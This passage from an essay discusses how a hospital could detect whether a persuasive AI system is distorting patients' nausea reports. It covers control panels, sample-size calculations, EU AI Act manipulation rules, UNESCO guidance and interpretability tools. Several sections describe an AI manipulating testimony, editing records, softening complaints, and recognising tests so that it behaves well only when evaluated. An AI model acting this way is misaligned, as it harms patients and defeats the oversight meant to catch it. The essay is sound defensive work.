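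Applying the rule about employees to patients would be disastrous, because nobody can independently establish that a patient feels dread, and the hospital could suppress a complaint of dread by declining to confirm it. The survey office should be free to publish what patients say, without their names, and the hospital should be free to publish a reply.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would give evaluators the kind of access employees have and let regulators block models with unacceptable risks, even for use inside a company. Such a law would give outsiders' findings consequences, but it would not protect the outsiders from persuasion by the system. The survey office's staff should therefore work without the system's help and talk to it as little as possible.

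### Reports from before the system arrived

Before the hospital switches the system on, the office should ask patients how they feel and record the words they choose. It should also ask calibration questions, such as how dark a grey circle is. If people who rated the circle 8 rate it 6 a year later, their use of the scale has probably changed. If they still rate it 8, that is only mildly reassuring, because the system could change how people rate nausea without affecting how they rate circles.

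The office should keep paper copies in several places. A system that could edit the early reports could hide any later change.

These records will become less useful with time. They can't include the feelings that a new drug produces, and people who grow up with the system will have no reports of their own from before it. For later comparisons, the office needs people whom the system is not influencing now.

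### How large a panel needs to be

An unexposed panel is a group of people who stay away from a system's influence so that others can compare their reports with everyone else's. The panel has to be large because patients differ so much from one another. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the office needs about

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

people in each. Here δ is the smallest shift it wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ. For a shift of 0.2 on a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2,

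n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2² / 0.2² ≈ 1,570

| Shift to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 252 |
| 0.2 | 1,570 |
| 0.1 | 6,280 |

One hospital could therefore detect a crude push, but would need to work with other hospitals to detect a subtle one. A shift of 0.2 is too small for a patient to notice, yet it could reverse the ranking of two treatments that patients rate almost equally.

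Earlier reports would reduce these numbers. If a patient's rating before exposure correlates at 0.7 with the later rating, adjusting for the earlier one leaves 51% of the variance (1 − 0.7²). About 800 people in each group would then be enough to detect a shift of 0.2.

On the other hand, patients in neighbouring beds talk, so the office may have to assign whole wards to one group or the other. Suppose each ward has 20 patients and 5% of the variation in ratings is between wards. Without the earlier reports, the office would have to multiply 1,570 by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, which is 1.95, and recruit about 3,060 people for each group.

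A large panel can still be unrepresentative. The people most willing to avoid a highly capable medical AI may be unusually healthy or unusually suspicious of AI. If they would rate their nausea 0.5 lower than other people even without avoiding the system, recruiting more people like them won't remove that difference. Choosing the panel by lottery would help, but members must be free to leave, and the sickest may leave first.

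The hospital could make it easier to stay on the panel by letting members benefit from the system's medical decisions. The system would choose their drugs, and nurses who had not talked with it would explain the choice. Members would never see its estimates or receive its messages. Both groups would then get the same quality of treatment, so the comparison would test the effect of the system's contact with patients. Members could also serve for a few months before newcomers replaced them, so nobody would have to give up contact with the system for good.

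### What a gap shows

Suppose the panel rates its nausea at 5.4 on average and the exposed patients rate theirs at 5.2. If the lottery worked and the difference is too large to be chance, contact with the system changed the ratings. The contact may have eased the patients' nausea or only changed what they wrote, so the difference alone doesn't show harm.

The office could check whether ratings still respond to a known change in how people feel. It could have half of each group, chosen by lottery, take an anti-nausea tablet an hour before the other half. Suppose the tablet lowers ratings during that hour by 2 points in the panel but by only 0.5 among exposed patients. If it relieves both groups equally, the exposed patients' ratings reflect a quarter of the change in their nausea. In the earlier formula, where a patient's answer moves a fraction *a* of the way from the feeling to the system's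 estimate, *a* would be 0.75.

A possible innocent explanation is that reassurance had already relieved most of the exposed patients' nausea, leaving less for the tablet to relieve. To rule this out, the office could repeat the test with patients in both groups who were vomiting equally often, although vomiting is an imperfect guide to how sick someone feels.

### More than one way to ask

If the office uses only one rating scale, the system has only one measure to target. The office could hire several teams that don't see one another's drafts. One team could use numbers, another could record patients' own words without offering a list, and a third could ask people who have had both treatments which felt worse. At least one vocabulary should come from the unexposed panel, or the system may supply the words for all of them.

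If the numbers improved while patients' own descriptions became bleaker, the office would know that the discrepancy needed explaining. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of distorting each of three methods. If the distortions are independent, the chance of all three being distorted is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the system has convinced patients that their nausea is mild, they will say so however they are asked, and the chance could stay near 20%. Using several methods is therefore a better defence against manipulated scales and wording than against a change in what patients believe.

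Patients should also be able to refuse to answer without losing any care. Refusals can distort the results, so the office should publish how many there were. For example, if 20 patients would rate their nausea 9 and 80 would rate it 4, the average is 5. If the sickest 20 refuse, the reported average is 4.

When patients revise a rating, the office should keep both versions with their dates. People often have good reasons to change their minds. But if revisions nearly always lower the rating after a talk with the system, and go either way after a talk with a nurse, the office should find out why. Complaints should reach the office without passing through the system, and patients should be able to complain about the questions as well as the treatment.

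Infants, sedated patients and many people with advanced dementia will need someone to speak for them. Where possible, this should be someone the patient chose beforehand. The advocate should be able to see the patient's records, demand a second opinion and file complaints. A lone advocate is an attractive target for persuasion, because the system has to convince only one person, who can't feel the patient's pain. Each patient should have two advocates, including one who has had no contact with the system.

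### Making the answers matter

The hospital could follow all these rules and still ignore the results. It might collect honest complaints about the first treatment for ten years and keep prescribing it as before.

To prevent this, the hospital and its system could write down, before each round of reports, what they will do if patients find the first treatment worse and what they will do if patients find the second worse. If the two plans are the same, the reports can't affect the decision, and the office will know that before any patient is asked to report. Afterwards it can check whether the hospital followed its plan.

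Reports shouldn't always decide the matter, since the treatment that feels worse may save more lives. A reasonable rule would be to act on the reports or justify not doing so. For example, if patients rate the first treatment at least 0.5 points worse for two months in a row, doctors might stop giving it to new patients unless the hospital publishes its reasons for continuing and the office accepts them. If a pause would be dangerous, the office could let the treatment continue while it considered those reasons.

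A persuasive system might be very good at giving reasons. In the debating experiments, AI lost its advantage over practised debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. A one-page limit might therefore help, though perhaps not much against a superintelligence. A named person at the hospital should also have to sign the answer and risk losing their job over it. It is unclear how anyone could hold the system itself to account in that way.

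### When nobody is left outside

The panel works only if the system hasn't influenced its members. They may never speak to it, but their relatives, their nurses and the people who write the news might. If half of a shift of 0.2 spreads to the panel, the gap between the groups falls to 0.1, and the office needs 6,280 people in each group to detect it. If the whole shift spreads, the gap disappears, and the result looks the same as if the system had influenced nobody.

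By then it may be too late to build a panel, which is a strong reason to start early. If the hospital introduces the system one ward at a time, the office can compare each ward with those still waiting. Regions could also use systems from different developers. A difference in reports between regions would suggest that at least one system was affecting them, but the comparison would miss any effect that all the systems shared. Keeping a whole community away from AI for decades might work better, but it would be hard to justify to children who had never agreed to it.

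The survey office may also come to depend on the system to choose the sample, translate interviews and analyse the results. A system with those jobs could leave out the sickest patients or soften what they said. The main calculation is a difference between two averages, which people can check by hand, so the office has little need to delegate it. For translation, the office could use two tools from different developers and have bilingual staff check a random selection.

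The office could also test its tools by adding a shift of 0.2 to copies of old records and checking whether the tools find it. This would work less well if a tool could recognise a test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe the danger of a system that learns when it is being evaluated, behaves well, and then returns to its old behaviour.

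Privacy is hard to arrange because a nurse can't treat severe nausea without knowing who has it. One solution is to have two channels. Patients would tell the nurse and the system how they feel, under their own names, to get help straight away. They would also give some private reports to the office, which would release only averages for large groups. If patients regularly reported a 4 to the system and a 7 to the office, that would suggest they were under pressure.

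But auditors investigating the difference would want to match each patient's private report to what the system had told that patient. The office could let a few auditors do this in a locked room, on computers with no outside connection, and take away only group results. Patients would then have to trust the auditors, and some would hold back in their reports, making the reports less useful.

### What the law already covers

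The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. According to the Commission's guidelines, four conditions must all hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
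- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, as can any other person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation.

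The ban can apply even if no human meant to manipulate anyone. One example in the guidelines is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they lead to better feedback from people. The hospital system might learn to reframe its questions in a similar way. The ban does not apply, though, if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

The ban would still protect testimony only weakly. A patient who writes 4 instead of 7 may not have made a "decision", and may suffer no significant harm unless a doctor then withholds a drug. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for harm as high. Authorities consider the scale of a practice when judging how serious the harm is, but the effect on individuals must also be significant, so an average shift of 0.2 would probably not qualify however many people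 it affected. The ban also excludes lawful persuasion, so a system that lowered ratings by telling patients true and well-chosen facts might not break any rule.

*Recital 29* of the Act, which explains the ban, also exempts medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, such as explicit patient consent. That sensibly protects a therapist who changes how patients think about their pain, but the hospital might claim the same protection for its system. The Act does not cover research and development before a system reaches the market, so a laboratory may study manipulative techniques, although tests in real-world conditions are not exempt.

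The ban has applied since February 2025, but the authorities have had little time to use it. A year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under any of the AI Act's prohibitions. In May 2026 the Commission noted in its first review of the list of bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, that countries were still choosing their enforcement authorities and had little practical experience. The Commission began its own enforcement on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

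Amendments that came into force in July 2026 added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. They also delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists no change to the ban on manipulation. The campaign group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits at home.

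UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, comes closer to the hospital's situation in one respect, because it covers some of the data the hospital's monitors collect. Besides brain data, it covers heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements if someone could use them to infer a person's mental state. UNESCO asks governments to require explicit consent or another legal basis for using such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that, under the Recommendation, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it. Children should be free to express their views when someone uses it on them, which is a good reason not to let an advocate replace a child who can speak.

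UNESCO also asks governments to deal with nudging and with "closed-loop" environments, which monitor a person's state and respond to it automatically. But the recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025), so its force depends on what each country writes into law. The recommendation also might not cover a system that influenced patients only by talking to them, without measuring anything.

### Looking inside the system

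The survey office can compare people's reports, but it can't tell from them what the system was trying to do. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might help. If engineers found that the hospital system was choosing its words according to how much they would lower a patient's rating, they would have evidence of manipulation even if no one had noticed it in the conversation.

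Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's words may therefore reveal fewer of its problems than before. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

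One tool for studying that activity uses two language models. The first describes another model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model had an unstated belief that it was being tested. Other methods supported the finding. The survey office would want to know whether its own tools had detected a test without reporting it when it gave them altered records. The tool also revealed what models had inferred about users, such as their occupation, so a similar one might show that the hospital system had identified a patient as eager to please.

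But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can be convincing but wrong. The office should treat each description as a lead to check in other ways.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. He estimates that about 90% of the units he examined in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, which would make the model much easier to understand than many had feared. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considers this work important but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what each unit does may not be enough to recognise manipulation, which could involve many units at once.

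The hospital system might also distort reports out of habit, with no plan for engineers to find, but the panel could still detect the effect on ratings. The two methods would therefore work best together. Engineers could use a gap in the ratings to decide where to look, and the office could choose which patients to ask again based on suspicious patterns inside the system.
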